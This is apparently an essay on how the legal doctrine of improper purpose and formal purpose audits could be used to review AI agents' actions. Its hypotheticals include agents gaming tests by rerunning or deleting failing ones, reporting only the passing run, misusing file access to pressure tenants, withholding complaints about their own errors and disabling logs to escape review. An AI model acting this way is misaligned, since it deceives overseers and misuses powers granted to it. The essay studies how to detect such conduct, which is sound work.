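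The agent had valid access to the files and was supposed to collect the rent. A reviewer using the method in *Padfield* would ask why it had that access. The access came with the repairs job, and the health notes are there to help people visiting a tenant's home, so the agent used a power given for repairs to put pressure on debtors. If it had merely noticed, while booking a plumber, that a tenant was both ill and behind with the rent, that would have been a side effect of a proper use. If the association had written that the agent may open files "only to book repairs", a reviewer might call the second search an excess of power, but would still have to find out why the agent opened the files.

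A programming agent is allowed to rerun its tests at any time, because tests sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to the program, such as a lost network connection. The program has a bug that makes one test fail at random half the time. The agent reruns the tests until everything passes and reports only the last run. With up to five attempts, its chance of getting a clean result is 31 in 32, or about 97%. The agent had permission to rerun the tests to find out whether the program worked, but it used that permission to obtain a pass. Rerunning them once after a network fault would have been proper, even if doing so raised the agent's score.

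A list of allowed actions would catch neither agent, because "open tenant file" and "run tests" are both on the list. Limiting the number of reruns might help, but a low limit would hinder honest debugging, and an agent could still misuse the reruns it was allowed.

Lists are even less useful when an agent misuses a power by declining to use it. *Padfield* and *Trafford v Blackpool* (2014), which Weightmans also describes, were both about refusals. In *Trafford*, a solicitor rented an office from the council, and her firm's claims against the council, mostly for people who had tripped, rose from 18 to 113 in a year. The council had no legal duty to renew her lease, and decided not to. The judge quashed the decision because its main or only purpose was to punish the firm. Similarly, an AI agent allowed to pass customers' complaints to a manager "when appropriate" could hold back the ones about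 its own mistakes. Checking its trace against a list would find no forbidden action, and the trace might not record any action.

### Whether this is just another name for irrelevant considerations

Courts can also set a decision aside because the official took something irrelevant into account. In the Blackpool case, the judge treated the wish to punish as both an improper purpose and an irrelevant consideration. An English judge said in 1963 that the difference between the two was only one of wording. If he was right, an auditor could ignore purpose and check only which facts went into a decision, which sounds much easier.

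The 1976 article argues that improper purpose and irrelevant considerations are separate ways of analysing a decision, and that each suits different situations. It accepts that improper purpose is probably the hardest ground in this area to define, and that lawyers tend to treat it as part of irrelevant considerations because that ground seems more certain. It also warns against treating abuse of discretion as a "grab-bag" from which a judge can always pull a ground to suit the result.

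An irrelevant consideration can affect a decision made for a proper purpose. The laboratory's purchasing agent might be looking for the lowest total cost, as its mandate requires, but favour a supplier because a web page praised the firm's charity work. The manager can probably fix that by telling the agent to ignore such material. A similar instruction may not work if the agent's purpose is to use up the budget. The agent can defend an order for gloves with relevant facts alone, such as the price, the discount and the number of boxes left on the shelf. If the manager rules out bulk discounts as a reason, the agent can find another reason or buy something else.

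"This will use up the budget" seems, logically, to be an irrelevant consideration too, and perhaps every improper purpose can be redescribed as one. But not every irrelevant consideration is an improper purpose, and the redescription could send the auditor to the wrong evidence. An auditor who checks only the inputs to one decision at a time can miss a purpose that connects many decisions. Someone who checked the file on a single Westminster flat might well have found only ordinary facts about housing. The evidence of purpose was in the choice of wards and in the target that remained after the legal advice.

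### Whether an AI model can have a purpose

The legal test depends on a state of mind, and many people doubt that an AI model has one. A language model generates text from patterns it learned in training, so if it writes that it wants a better score, it may only be producing what people write in that position, without having any purpose of its own.

Sometimes the purpose behind an agent's action is that of the person who instructed it, and it can be judged without a theory of whether machines have purposes. The prefect in *Pariset* was carrying out the finance minister's instructions, and the commission that cancelled Roncarelli's licence was carrying out Duplessis's. In both cases the judges looked to the purpose behind the instruction. Similarly, if a shop's owner tells an agent to give refunds only to customers who delete bad reviews, the relevant purpose is the owner's, which is to get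 bad reviews removed.

Purpose is harder to judge when nobody asked for the bad end, as with the rerun tests. In these cases, a reviewer can use a functional reading of purpose, checking what the model's choices depend on and leaving aside what it experiences. Suppose the programming agent stops rerunning the tests when a pass no longer affects its score, even though it still doesn't know whether the program works. Suppose it also looks for another way to get a pass when someone disables reruns, such as deleting the failing test. Its choices then depend on the score rather than on whether the program works, so it seems reasonable to call the score its purpose. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a broader version of this idea, in which we treat a system as having goals when doing so reliably predicts its behaviour.

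Courts already attribute purposes to bodies that have no mind of their own, such as Sydney's council. This gives some support for attributing purposes to AI agents, but it is limited because councils are made up of people who do have minds. In *Eclairs*, six directors gave evidence, and the trial judge made findings about what they individually wanted.

The functional reading keeps much of the legal test. It separates purposes from side effects, since removing a side effect should not change the agent's choice. It doesn't treat the agent's explanation as conclusive, and it gives the reviewer a purpose for the agent's action to compare with the purpose of the power.

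Testing what a model's choices are sensitive to doesn't fully capture purpose, because a choice can be sensitive to something that nobody would call a purpose. If a model tends to pick the first supplier in an alphabetical list, the order affects its choice, but the model isn't trying to promote suppliers whose names begin with A. The order is closer to an irrelevant consideration. A reviewer can reduce the confusion by also checking whether the agent finds new means when the first one fails, but some cases will remain unclear. A court also asks what an official was trying to do on a particular day, whereas an experiment shows what a model tends to do, and the run under review may have been unusual.

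Awareness is the biggest loss in applying the legal test to a model. Justice Rand described malice as acting for a purpose "knowingly foreign" to the administration of the statute, and the Westminster auditor had to find wilful misconduct before he could make the leaders repay the council's losses. Sensitivity to a score doesn't show that a model knew it was doing anything wrong, or that it knew anything. That would matter a great deal to anyone who wanted to blame the model, but it hardly matters for cancelling an order or withdrawing an agent's access, because courts set aside decisions even when the people who made them were entirely sincere.

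## Deciding cases of mixed purposes

Officials, trustees and company directors often act for several purposes at once, as the laboratory's agent would if it ordered gloves partly to restock and partly to use up the budget. Judges have developed six main tests for such decisions, which differ mostly in how much an unauthorised purpose has to matter to make the decision invalid.

### A single purpose or a genuine one

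The strictest test comes from trust law. In *Duke of Portland v Topham* (1864), a House of Lords case about a power to share out a family fund, Lord Westbury said that the holder of such a power must use it with "an entire and single view" to its real purpose. Under this exclusive-purpose test, any unauthorised purpose invalidates the decision, however minor. This suits someone who divides other people's money and has no legitimate personal interest in who gets it. It also gives him no reason to look for a respectable purpose to add to a bad one.

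The exclusive-purpose test works badly for people who have a lot to decide. Justice Dixon of the High Court of Australia warned in 1938 that judging acts by their purposes could require "an almost infinite analysis of the fears and desires" behind them. The UK Supreme Court later quoted the passage in *Eclairs*. An AI agent may mention a dozen considerations in its trace before it buys a box of gloves. An auditor applying the test would also have to condemn many decisions any sensible person would have made. Chancery judges may not have gone that far. Lord Sumption cited a line of trust cases going back to 1858. As he read them, an improper purpose invalidated a trustee's decision only if the trustee would not have made it without that purpose.

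The House of Lords was much more lenient in *Westminster Corporation v London and North Western Railway* (1905). The corporation had the power to provide public lavatories and built some under Parliament Street in London, with an entrance on each side, so pedestrians could also use the passage to cross the road. A railway company that owned property on the street complained that the corporation had really built a subway, which it had no power to do. The House of Lords sided with the corporation. Lord Macnaghten said it was not enough that the corporation had expected people to cross that way. The company had to show that the lavatories were a pretence and not really wanted there.

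On this approach, a decision stands if it genuinely serves an authorised purpose. The corporation didn't have to wall off a useful passage to prove its motives were pure. But almost any real need is enough, so only pretexts fail. The agent could order gloves mainly to use up the budget and still pass the test if the laboratory was at all short of them. Some lawyers instead read the case as an early example of the dominant-purpose test, since providing lavatories does seem to have been the corporation's main purpose.

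### The main purpose

Under the dominant-purpose test, a decision stands if its main purpose was authorised. Courts developed the test largely for company directors. In *Mills v Mills* (1938), the High Court of Australia upheld the directors' vote for a share issue that strengthened the managing director's own position. Justice Dixon thought judges could not be as exacting with directors who manage a company as with a trustee who divides a fund. He said the court must look for the "substantial object" that formed the real ground of the board's action.

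The Privy Council applied the test in *Howard Smith Ltd v Ampol Petroleum Ltd* (1974). Two shareholders who together held a majority of a company opposed a takeover bid by Howard Smith, which the directors favoured. The directors issued Howard Smith enough new shares to reduce the two to a minority. They had matched the size of the issue to the company's need for capital, after lawyers told them that raising capital was the only proper ground for it. After a 28-day trial, the judge found that the need was real but not yet critical, and that the directors' primary purpose was to dilute their opponents' holdings. The Privy Council agreed that the issue was invalid.

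Courts have applied the same test to governments, in Hong Kong's *Wah Kai* case and in *Merabishvili v Georgia* (2017) at the European Court of Human Rights. The European Convention on Human Rights lets states restrict some rights, for example by detaining a suspect before trial, but only for certain purposes. Georgia had detained a former prime minister on criminal charges. One night in December 2013, officials secretly took him from his cell and questioned him about the death of an earlier prime minister and about a former president's finances. The judges held, by nine votes to eight, that getting this information had by then become the main purpose of his detention.

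An AI agent's purpose can change in the same way. It might suspend a customer's account during a fraud check and, after the check finds no fraud, keep the account suspended because the customer complains a lot. A reviewer should judge the continued suspension separately from the original one.

The dominant-purpose test can uphold a decision even when a minor, forbidden purpose changed the outcome. Suppose the laboratory's agent orders gloves mainly to restock, but would have waited for a supplier's August discount if it had not also been trying to use up July's money. The order stands because its main purpose was restocking, yet the laboratory has paid too much because of a purpose that the mandate forbids.

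### Whether it would have happened anyway

Judges can decide cases of mixed purposes by asking whether the decision-maker would have acted the same way without the unauthorised purpose. In *Thompson v Randwick Municipal Council* (1950), a Sydney council tried to take more land than it needed for a new road, so that it could resell the surplus at a profit and reduce the cost of the road. The High Court of Australia held that the council had abused its powers, even if profit was not its only purpose, because it would not have tried to take the land without the prospect of that profit.

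The same court extended this but-for test to company powers in *Whitehouse v Carlton House Pty* (1987). A father who ran a family company had issued shares to his sons to keep control away from his former wife and his daughters. The majority preferred the view that an improper purpose defeats a share issue if "the power would not have been exercised" without it, whether that purpose was the dominant one or only one of several significant causes.

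This test is attractive because a court undoes a decision that exists only because someone misused a power, and keeps one that would have been the same anyway. However, the judge has to work out what would have happened without the misuse, and the person who made the decision has a strong incentive to say that it would have been the same. The test also has logical difficulties, for instance when either of two improper purposes would have been enough by itself. Finally, an agent can pass by luck, since one that always tries to use up the budget will pass whenever the shelf happens to be empty.

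### Material influence and the pensions case

English public law is stricter. The Inner London Education Authority (ILEA) had the power to publish information about local government. It used this power to hire an advertising agency for a campaign about the government's plans to limit the authority's spending. In *R v ILEA, ex parte Westminster City Council* (1986), Mr Justice Glidewell found that the authority wanted both to inform Londoners and to win them over to its side. Only the first purpose was lawful. He held the decision unlawful because the wish to persuade had materially influenced it, and he did not need to decide which purpose was the main one.

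Under this material-influence test, judges don't have to rank an official's purposes or guess what the official might otherwise have done. They send the decision back, and the official decides again on lawful grounds. This respects the official's role, but it can waste time if the official then makes the same decision. "Material" is also vague, so two reviewers could easily disagree about whether a purpose that an agent mentions once in its trace had a material influence.

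Judges allow an exception when the result would clearly have been the same without the improper purpose, but a dispute about pensions shows how hard this is to apply. The Social Security Administration Act 1992 required the Work and Pensions Secretary to review every year whether certain benefits had kept their value against prices, "estimated in such manner as the Secretary of State thinks fit". Public service pensions then rose by the same percentage as those benefits. For years ministers had used the Retail Price Index (RPI). The government that took office in May 2010 needed to cut spending and switched to the Consumer Price Index (CPI), which usually rises more slowly. Pensions therefore went up by 3.1% in April 2011 instead of 4.6%. The Chancellor expected the wider switch to save more than £6 billion a year by the end of the Parliament, and over time it could cost pension scheme members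 as much as 15% of their benefits on average. Trade unions argued that the minister had used a power to measure prices for the purpose of saving money.

In *The Staff Side of the Police Negotiating Board v Secretary of State* (2011), the High Court split two to one on this point. Lord Justice Elias and Mr Justice Sales thought that a minister with two fair ways of measuring prices could choose the cheaper one. Even if they were wrong about that, they were satisfied that the minister would have chosen CPI anyway. They accepted from the evidence that ministers had independently come to think CPI was the better measure for pensioners. For example, RPI included mortgage interest, although only 7% of pensioners had a mortgage.

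Mr Justice McCombe dissented on both points. He thought the Act required the minister to look for a good measure of prices without regard to the likely result. In his view, savings had come first at every stage, beginning with a memorandum about a meeting held two days after the government took office. The Treasury's witness gave six reasons for the change, and McCombe thought only the last came close to addressing the question in the Act. No government witness had said unequivocally that the decision would have been the same without the savings.

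All three judges had the same documents, and none doubted the minister's good faith. They disagreed partly about which hypothetical to consider. Elias and Sales accepted that the minister would not have switched when he did without the economic crisis. But they considered what he would have done if he had been required to choose the better index without considering cost, and were sure that he would have chosen CPI. McCombe pointed out that CPI had existed since 1996 and that no earlier review had used it. That suggests a minister who did not need to find savings might never have reopened the question.

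Anyone who applies a but-for test to an AI agent has to make the same choice. An auditor could remove the unspent budget only from the agent's comparison of possible orders, and might find that the agent still chooses the gloves. Or the auditor could remove the unspent budget from the whole week, and might find that the agent would never have looked at the glove shelf. A mandate that adopts a but-for test should specify which version the auditor must use. The first is usually fairer, because a bad reason for considering a question is often harmless if the question is then answered properly.

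The unions lost again in the Court of Appeal in *Piper & Police Neg Bd. & Ors. v. SSWP & Anor* (2012), which lawyers usually call *FDA* after one of the unions. Lord Neuberger thought the minister could consider the cost, but only to a limited extent. Before choosing an index he considered less good, the minister would normally need to show that the two were almost equally good, that the saving was significant and that the need for it was clear. The switch to CPI plainly met those conditions, so it was lawful.

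Lord Neuberger then considered what would follow if cost were legally irrelevant. A decision is normally invalid if an irrelevant factor played a significant part in it, but a court can exceptionally uphold it if the official would clearly have reached the same conclusion without that factor. He quoted an earlier judge's warning that "probability is not enough". The result must have been inevitable, because otherwise judges would end up deciding the merits themselves. The government met even this standard. Every difference its advisers had considered between the indices favoured CPI, and nobody had given the minister a reason to keep RPI, except presumably that the government had always used it.

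The government's lawyer had conceded that the need to save money was the main reason for the change. If saving money was an improper purpose, the change would therefore probably have failed the dominant-purpose test, even though it would have passed a normally stricter test under that test's exception.

### Who has to prove it

American courts have a related test that divides the burden of proof. In *Mt. Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle* (1977), an Ohio school board had declined to renew a teacher's contract. It cited his lack of tact in telling a radio station about a memorandum on teachers' dress and making obscene gestures at students. The Constitution protected the call but not the gestures. The US Supreme Court held that the teacher first had to show that his protected speech was a "motivating factor" in the decision. The board then had to prove that it would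 probably have made the same decision without the protected speech.

The Court wanted the teacher to be neither worse off nor better off for having spoken. Without the second step, a teacher who was about to lose his job for good reasons could save it by calling a radio station. The approach also puts the harder burden on the side with the better evidence. That would suit disputes between a company that runs an AI agent and a customer whom the agent has treated badly, because the company has the traces and can run the agent again. Its weakness is that an organisation that already knows which reasons are acceptable can put together a convincing case afterwards. The organisation also has to prove less than an English minister does, since the board had to show only that it would probably have made the same decision anyway.

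### The board that stopped its opponents from voting

In *Eclairs*, a single board decision could have passed one of these tests and failed another. JKX Oil & Gas, a London-listed company that worked mainly in Russia and Ukraine, had two large shareholders, Eclairs with 27.55% of the shares and Glengary with 11.45%. In March 2013 Eclairs called for a meeting to remove the chief executive and another director. The board suspected a corporate raid, an attempt to gain control of a company without paying the other shareholders a proper price. It sent notices asking both shareholders, and the people behind them, about their interests in the shares and any agreements between them. They answered promptly and denied having any agreement, but the board didn't believe them.

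On 30 May, six days before the annual general meeting, the board resolved to use its power to restrict shares whenever it had reason to think such answers were false. The restriction notices, issued the next day, suspended both shareholders' votes and limited their right to transfer shares. The votes mattered because the board wanted the meeting to pass two special resolutions. Each needed a 75% majority, so Eclairs alone could block them.

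Some directors had been open about this. The Court of Appeal's *JKX Oil & Gas Plc & Ors v Eclairs Group Ltd* (2014) quotes an email that the chairman sent the other directors three weeks before the board's decision, telling them that management was looking at "any possibility of the Eclair/Glengary votes not being valid". Mr Miller, the technical director, could not attend on 30 May, so he emailed his vote for the restrictions "with the objective of preventing them from voting".

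Seven directors took part in the decision, and the trial judge, Mr Justice Mann, made findings about six of them:

- Mr Ferguson wanted only to get the information.
- Mr Shah gave about the same importance to getting the information and to stopping the votes.
- Mrs Dubin, Mr Moore, Mr Miller and Lord Oxford thought that stopping the votes was worth doing for its own sake.

The lawyers ran out of time to question Mr Murray about his purpose. All seven directors knew that the notices were meant to get information, but four of them had used the power mainly to influence the meeting. The judge treated influencing the meeting as the board's primary purpose and set the restrictions aside.

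During the closing speeches, the judge asked whether the directors, who genuinely wanted the information and believed that the shareholders were hiding it, would have imposed the same restrictions for that reason alone. He thought it "likely, and to be frank virtually inevitable" that they would. However, neither side had argued this point, and the directors had not claimed it in their evidence. They had defended the restrictions as a proper way to defeat a raid. If the shareholders' lawyers had known that the point mattered, they might have asked more about what the directors were thinking in the weeks before the decision. The judge therefore refused to let the company rely on it, and the company did not appeal against that refusal.

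The company appealed on other grounds and won by two to one in the Court of Appeal. The majority thought the proper-purpose rule had no significant role in this kind of power, because the shareholders could have ended the restrictions by telling the truth. The UK Supreme Court disagreed and restored Mr Justice Mann's decision. Lord Sumption pointed out that a board can reasonably believe a true answer is false, so an honest shareholder might have no way to end the restrictions. The restrictions also hurt other shareholders who wanted Eclairs and Glengary to vote with them.

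The restrictions were invalid under the dominant-purpose test because the board's main purpose was to stop the votes. They could have been valid under the but-for test if the company had been allowed to prove what the judge thought almost inevitable.

Even then, the but-for test might not have saved them. Lord Sumption insisted that courts should compare only the purposes the directors actually had, not ones they might have had. The trial judge found that the majority did want the information, but that once they turned to the restrictions, they were interested only in the effect on the meeting. A board in that position may have had no proper purpose for the restrictions, even if it would have found one when told to think again. Similarly, if an auditor reruns an AI agent without the bad reason and it makes the same choice for a new reason, that doesn't show that the new reason played any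 part in the original run.

### Lord Sumption's argument and its critics

Lord Sumption thought courts should identify the "dominant" purpose by asking which purpose caused the decision. He saw practical problems with the alternative, which was to look for the purpose the directors felt most strongly about. A director whose reasons all point the same way has no need to rank them at the time, and ranking them later, during a lawsuit, is likely to be "both artificial and defensive". The problem gets worse with several directors, each with a different point of view.

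Lord Sumption argued mainly from principle. By statute, directors may use their powers "only" for the purposes for which they hold them, so even a minor improper purpose is a breach of duty. Yet courts let some of these decisions stand. He argued that the only rational explanation is that some breaches cause no injustice, not that courts tolerate small breaches. A court can identify the harmless ones by asking whether the board would have made the same decision without the improper purpose. If it would not have, he thought it irrational to uphold the decision just because the directors also had proper reasons and perhaps cared more about them. He believed that Justice Dixon in *Mills* and the Privy Council in *Howard Smith* had really been applying this test.

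Of the other four justices, only Lord Hodge agreed with all of this. Lord Mance, Lord Neuberger and Lord Clarke declined to endorse the argument about causation, because the case didn't depend on it and the parties hadn't argued it orally. The court had put the idea in a draft judgment, then withdrawn the draft after the parties responded. Lord Clarke was inclined to agree with Lord Sumption but preferred to wait for a case that raised the point.

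Lord Mance, with Lord Neuberger's agreement, also had some sympathy for a simple but-for test, but he gave four reasons for caution. First, according to one textbook, "only" in the statute means "primarily", in which case a minor improper purpose may not be a breach. Second, he was not convinced that the earlier judges had meant what Lord Sumption thought. They might have meant the but-for test as an additional ground for setting a decision aside, even when its main purpose was proper. Third, directors would be just as defensive about what they would have done as about what they mainly wanted, and their main purpose is more likely to show up in messages from the time. Fourth, nobody had settled whether directors would have to show that they would probably have made the same decision or that they inevitably would have.

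His point about evidence is strong for company directors, because nobody can rerun the board's decision of 30 May 2013. It is weaker for AI agents, because an auditor can often rerun an agent with one reason removed, and the reasons an agent records at the time may not be the ones that influenced it. His question about the standard of proof applies equally to agents and directors, but a principal can answer it for an agent in the mandate.

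### One order under six tests

Suppose the laboratory's budget year ends on 31 July and £1,000 is unspent on 24 July. The agent orders £900 worth of gloves. Its main purpose is to use up the money, but the stock is about to fall below the minimum level, and the agent would have placed the same order that day just to restock. In practice, a reviewer would rarely know all this for certain.

| Test | Result for the glove order | Errors it makes more likely |
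|---|---|---|
| Exclusive purpose | Falls, because the agent had an unauthorised purpose. | Cancelling useful orders because of a trivial purpose. |
| Authorised purpose genuinely served | Stands, because the laboratory really needed gloves. | Passing orders in which the real need played only a small part. |
| Dominant purpose | Falls, because the main purpose was to use up the money. | Cancelling orders that the agent would have placed anyway, and passing orders that a minor bad purpose tipped. |
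| But-for | Stands, because the agent would have placed the same order. | Passing an agent that had a bad purpose and was lucky enough to have a good reason too. |
| Material influence | Falls, unless it is clear that the order would inevitably have been the same. | Cancelling orders that would probably have been the same. |
| Shifting burden | Stands, if whoever defends the order proves that it would probably have been the same. | Passing orders with good explanations made up later, and cancelling proper orders with poor records. |

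### Routine acts and grave acts

For routine acts that are easy to reverse, the but-for test is probably the best choice, with probability as the standard of proof. If the manager cancelled the glove order, she would have to place it again the next day. An organisation that runs an agent thousands of times a day can't investigate every stray purpose, and testing what the agent would otherwise have done is easier than ranking its purposes.

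There is a good argument against this. Each glove order may be harmless, but an agent that keeps trying to use up budgets will eventually order gloves when the shelf is full. The dominant-purpose test would give an earlier warning. Under Lord Sumption's distinction between a breach of duty and its consequences, the reviewer can let the order stand and still record that the agent had a prohibited purpose. If the same purpose keeps appearing, the manager should change the agent or its mandate, even though no single order failed the test.

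The material-influence test is better suited to grave acts, such as deleting records, signing a lease or locking a customer out of an account. The principal may be unable to undo a mistake, so more false alarms are acceptable. Grave acts are also rarer, which leaves time for a person to review each one. The English exception, with its demanding standard of proof, should apply. Suppose an agent in a chemical plant shuts down a pump both because of a gas leak and to finish its task sooner. Any competent operator would have stopped the pump because of the leak alone, so the shutdown should stand.

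But a strict test can do harm where the stakes are high. If an agent must first be sure that no improper purpose influenced its decision to stop a pump, it may stop the pump too late. The test is therefore better suited to a person who approves a grave act in advance, or reviews it afterwards, than to an automatic check that blocks the act in an emergency. English courts also apply the material-influence test to minor public decisions as well as grave ones, and in *FDA* the judges were ready, if necessary, to use the exception to uphold a decision that affected millions of people.

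Some purposes call for the stricter test even when the act is minor. Lord Sumption suggested that the more lenient rule for directors might not apply if dishonesty or personal interest influenced the decision. Lord Justice Briggs, who dissented in the Court of Appeal, noted that a trustee's decision is generally open to challenge if it rests even partly on self-interest. The closest equivalent for an AI agent is a purpose such as avoiding a limit, hiding a mistake or escaping a check. For example, an agent might turn off a log partly to save disk space and partly to avoid review. The act is minor and reversible, but the principal depends on that log to find out what else the agent does.

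The laboratory manager could write these rules into clause 6 of the mandate. An order made partly for a prohibited purpose would be valid if the agent would probably have chosen the same order without that purpose. A stricter test would apply if the act was irreversible or the purpose was to avoid a limit or a check. The act would then be invalid if the purpose had any real influence, unless the agent would certainly have done the same without it.

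## Formal definitions of acting for a purpose

Judges ask what an act was for, but they rarely define what it means to act for a purpose. Software that checks purposes needs such a definition, and American hospitals gave computer scientists a practical reason to try to write one. A federal privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), lets hospital staff use medical records only for certain purposes, such as treatment and billing. Checking this by hand is slow and error-prone. The hard part is determining the purpose of each action, and earlier programs worked only if somebody had already labelled the actions with their purposes.

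In *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*, Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011) argue for a definition under which an act is for a purpose if the person chose it while planning to achieve that purpose.

### Why planning matters

An act can be for a purpose without achieving it, so a simpler definition that required success would be too narrow. A doctor who orders a test to find out what is wrong has ordered it for diagnosis even if the test finds nothing. The act also doesn't have to be necessary for the purpose. If either a scan or a specialist's opinion would be enough for a diagnosis, neither is necessary, but whichever the doctor chooses is still for diagnosis.

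Tschantz and colleagues require only that the act not be redundant, a weaker condition they take from the philosopher John Mackie's work on causation. An act is redundant if the purpose would have been served just as well had the person skipped it and done everything else the same. A doctor who can already see the fracture on an X-ray but still sends the X-ray to a specialist has added a redundant step, unless the second opinion improves the diagnosis.

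Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2012), in *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies (Full Version)*, checked the definition against ordinary usage. They gave 187 people, recruited online, a hospital policy that allowed staff to share a patient's record with an outside specialist only for treatment. In one scenario, a case worker shared a record to get the patient treated, but the treatment failed. Of the participants, 95% thought the case worker had obeyed the policy. In another, the case worker shared the record only to cut the hospital's costs, but the specialist treated the patient successfully. In that case, 71% thought the case worker had broken the policy and 24% thought not.

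The scenarios stated the case worker's plan and goal outright, which may have led people to base their judgments on these. Some who disagreed with the majority reasoned that anyone planning treatment would have shared the record. The House of Lords reasoned similarly that the Westminster lavatories were lawful because people really needed them.

### Scoring a plan

To make the definition precise enough for a program, Tschantz and colleagues use a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of planning under uncertainty. It has five parts:

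- the states that the world can be in, such as "the X-ray is unclear";
- the actions available;
- *t*(*s*, *a*, *s′*), the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*;
- *r*(*s*, *a*), the reward, which measures how far action *a* in state *s* serves the purpose;
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Each purpose has its own reward function, while the states, actions and probabilities stay the same. A strategy assigns an action to every state. The value of taking action *a* in state *s*, and then planning as well as possible, is

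*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ *t*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) *V*(*s′*),

where the sum covers every possible next state and *V*(*s*) is the highest *Q* available in state *s*. A strategy is optimal if it always picks an action with the highest *Q*.

An optimal strategy can still contain redundant acts, such as sending an X-ray to a specialist after the doctor has made a diagnosis, because they don't lower the strategy's value. Tschantz and colleagues therefore add an action called "stop", worth zero, and require every other action in the strategy to have a *Q* above zero.

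### The physician who refers a patient to himself

Their main example is a hospital doctor who also owns a private practice that analyses X-rays with a new technique. He takes a patient's X-ray at the hospital and sends it to his own practice. He is allowed to do this only for treatment, but the hospital's auditor suspects that he did it for profit.

In the auditor's model, the X-ray shows the problem immediately with probability 0.9. Otherwise the doctor needs his practice's analysis, which leads to a diagnosis with probability 0.8. For the purpose of treatment, a diagnosis has a reward of 12 and every other action has a reward of 0. The papers don't specify a discount factor, so this example uses 0.9.

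Suppose the log shows that the X-ray was clear and the doctor sent it anyway before making his diagnosis. Diagnosing at once was worth 12. Sending the X-ray first delayed the diagnosis by a step, which reduced its value to 0.9 × 12 = 10.8. Nobody planning only for treatment would have done that, so the auditor has proved a violation.

Now suppose the X-ray was unclear. Sending it was worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 12 = 8.64, and stopping was worth 0. A doctor planning for treatment and a doctor who wanted the fee would both have sent it, so the doctor who sent it has what Tschantz and colleagues call "tenable deniability".

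The audit algorithm in the 2012 paper takes a model, a purpose and a log, and makes three checks.

1. It checks whether the log is possible under the model. A log fails if it contains a step that could not have happened, or if the person did different things in the same state.
2. It compares the *Q* of each logged action with the best available in that state. A lower *Q* means the action was not optimal for the purpose.
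3. It looks for any action other than "stop" whose *Q* is zero or less, which means the action was redundant.

A log that fails any check doesn't fit the purpose. Under an "only for treatment" rule, a log that doesn't fit treatment proves a violation, whereas under a "not for profit" rule, a log that doesn't fit profit is supposed to prove that the doctor complied. A log that fits the purpose is inconclusive under either rule. With a "not for" rule, Tschantz and colleagues advise auditors to investigate only logs that fit the forbidden purpose and no permitted one, since a doctor with a good medical explanation will give it.

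### How far to trust the result

The proof of compliance is weaker than it looks, because the algorithm tests one purpose at a time. In the profit version of the model, each referral is worth 9 and a diagnosis is worth nothing. A doctor who cared only about profit would therefore stop after the referral. When the doctor who needlessly sent off a clear X-ray goes on to make a diagnosis, the algorithm treats the diagnosis as redundant for profit and reports that he obeyed the "not for profit" rule. But he may well have wanted both to make money and to treat his patient. The diagnosis is also redundant for profit in the unclear case, so on the paper's own numbers only the part of the log up to the referral fits profit as well as treatment, although Tschantz and colleagues write that the whole log does.

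The proof of a violation depends on the auditor's model. If a second opinion raised the value of a diagnosis from 12 to 14, sending the clear X-ray would be worth 0.9 × 14 = 12.6 with a discount factor of 0.9. That is more than 12, so the same log would be inconclusive. With a discount factor of 0.8, the referral would be worth 11.2 and would be a violation again. Nobody can observe a discount factor, and two careful auditors could easily choose different ones.

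The model also assumes perfect planning. Tschantz and colleagues accept that this holds people to too high a standard. An "only for" audit will flag somebody who pursued the permitted purpose but planned badly, and a "not for" audit will miss somebody who pursued a prohibited purpose but planned badly. AI agents also plan imperfectly, and they often choose their words and actions partly at random, so an agent may do different things in the same state and fail the first check for every purpose. An auditor can avoid this by counting the agent's history as part of the state, but this makes the model much larger.

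AI agents are easier to audit than doctors in one respect. The algorithm requires a record of the state the person was in, such as whether the X-ray was clear. A hospital's access log may not include that, but an agent's trace usually includes what the agent had read before it acted. In *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use*, Tschantz, Datta and Wing extend the approach to rules about using information, with a model in which the planner can't observe everything. The extension suits cases like the housing association's agent, which misused what it read in tenants' files.

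### A traveller with two purposes

The physician's audit considers treatment and profit separately. The 2011 paper also gives an example of someone pursuing two purposes at once. A man in Philadelphia has a business meeting in New York and an invitation to lecture in Washington, where the conference will pay his travel costs. He would rather drive than fly, because flying costs more, but he has time to attend both events only if he flies to both.

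In the paper's text, driving to an event scores 2, flying scores 1 and missing it scores 0. On those scores, flying to both events is never worth more than driving to one. The example works if driving scores 3 and flying scores 2, with a discount factor of 0.9. Driving to one event is then worth 3, and flying to both is worth 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8, so he flies.

Under a but-for test, his flight to New York was "for" the lecture in Washington, because he would have driven to New York if he had not been planning to lecture. The conference should then apparently pay for that flight. By the same reasoning, the Washington flight was for the business meeting. Both conclusions seem wrong, and no conference would agree to pay for the New York flight.

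One possible answer builds on Tschantz and colleagues' suggestion that redundancy should be checked in both directions. The purpose must have been needed to produce the choice, as in the but-for test, and the act must have been needed to serve the purpose. The New York flight fails the second requirement because the man could have skipped it and still given his lecture. The Washington flight meets both requirements for the lecture. The meeting only constrained how he travelled to Washington, since he had to leave time for New York.

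Constraints of this kind are common in the work of AI agents. A purchasing agent may pay for express delivery of gloves because the laboratory closes on Friday. It would have used ordinary post if the laboratory had stayed open, but the closure is not the purpose of the purchase. An auditor who used only a but-for test could mistake the deadline for a purpose.

People also consider purposes one after another. Yahoo's privacy policy promised not to contact children for marketing. Tschantz and colleagues imagine that Yahoo gives its games site a name that is easier to market, then notifies all the site's users, including children, so that they can update their bookmarks. Although marketing led to the new name, and so to the message, Tschantz and colleagues think the message was for customer service, because Yahoo had already chosen the name and was no longer thinking about marketing when it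 decided to send it.

The majority in the pensions case likewise disregarded the government's reasons for reopening the question of the price index. This approach leaves a loophole. The laboratory's agent could put off small orders all spring so that the shelf is empty in July, then place a large order purely to restock. The large order is proper when judged on its own, so an auditor has to examine the earlier delays as separate decisions with their own purposes.

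### A numerical but-for test

The planning model needs a reward function for each purpose, which is hard to write for most real jobs. An auditor who can run an agent many times has a simpler option. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who studies causation, defined the probability of necessity. For a reason and an act, it is the probability that the act would not have happened without the reason, given that the reason was present and the act did happen. Under two assumptions it equals

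(P(act | reason present) − P(act | reason absent)) / P(act | reason present).

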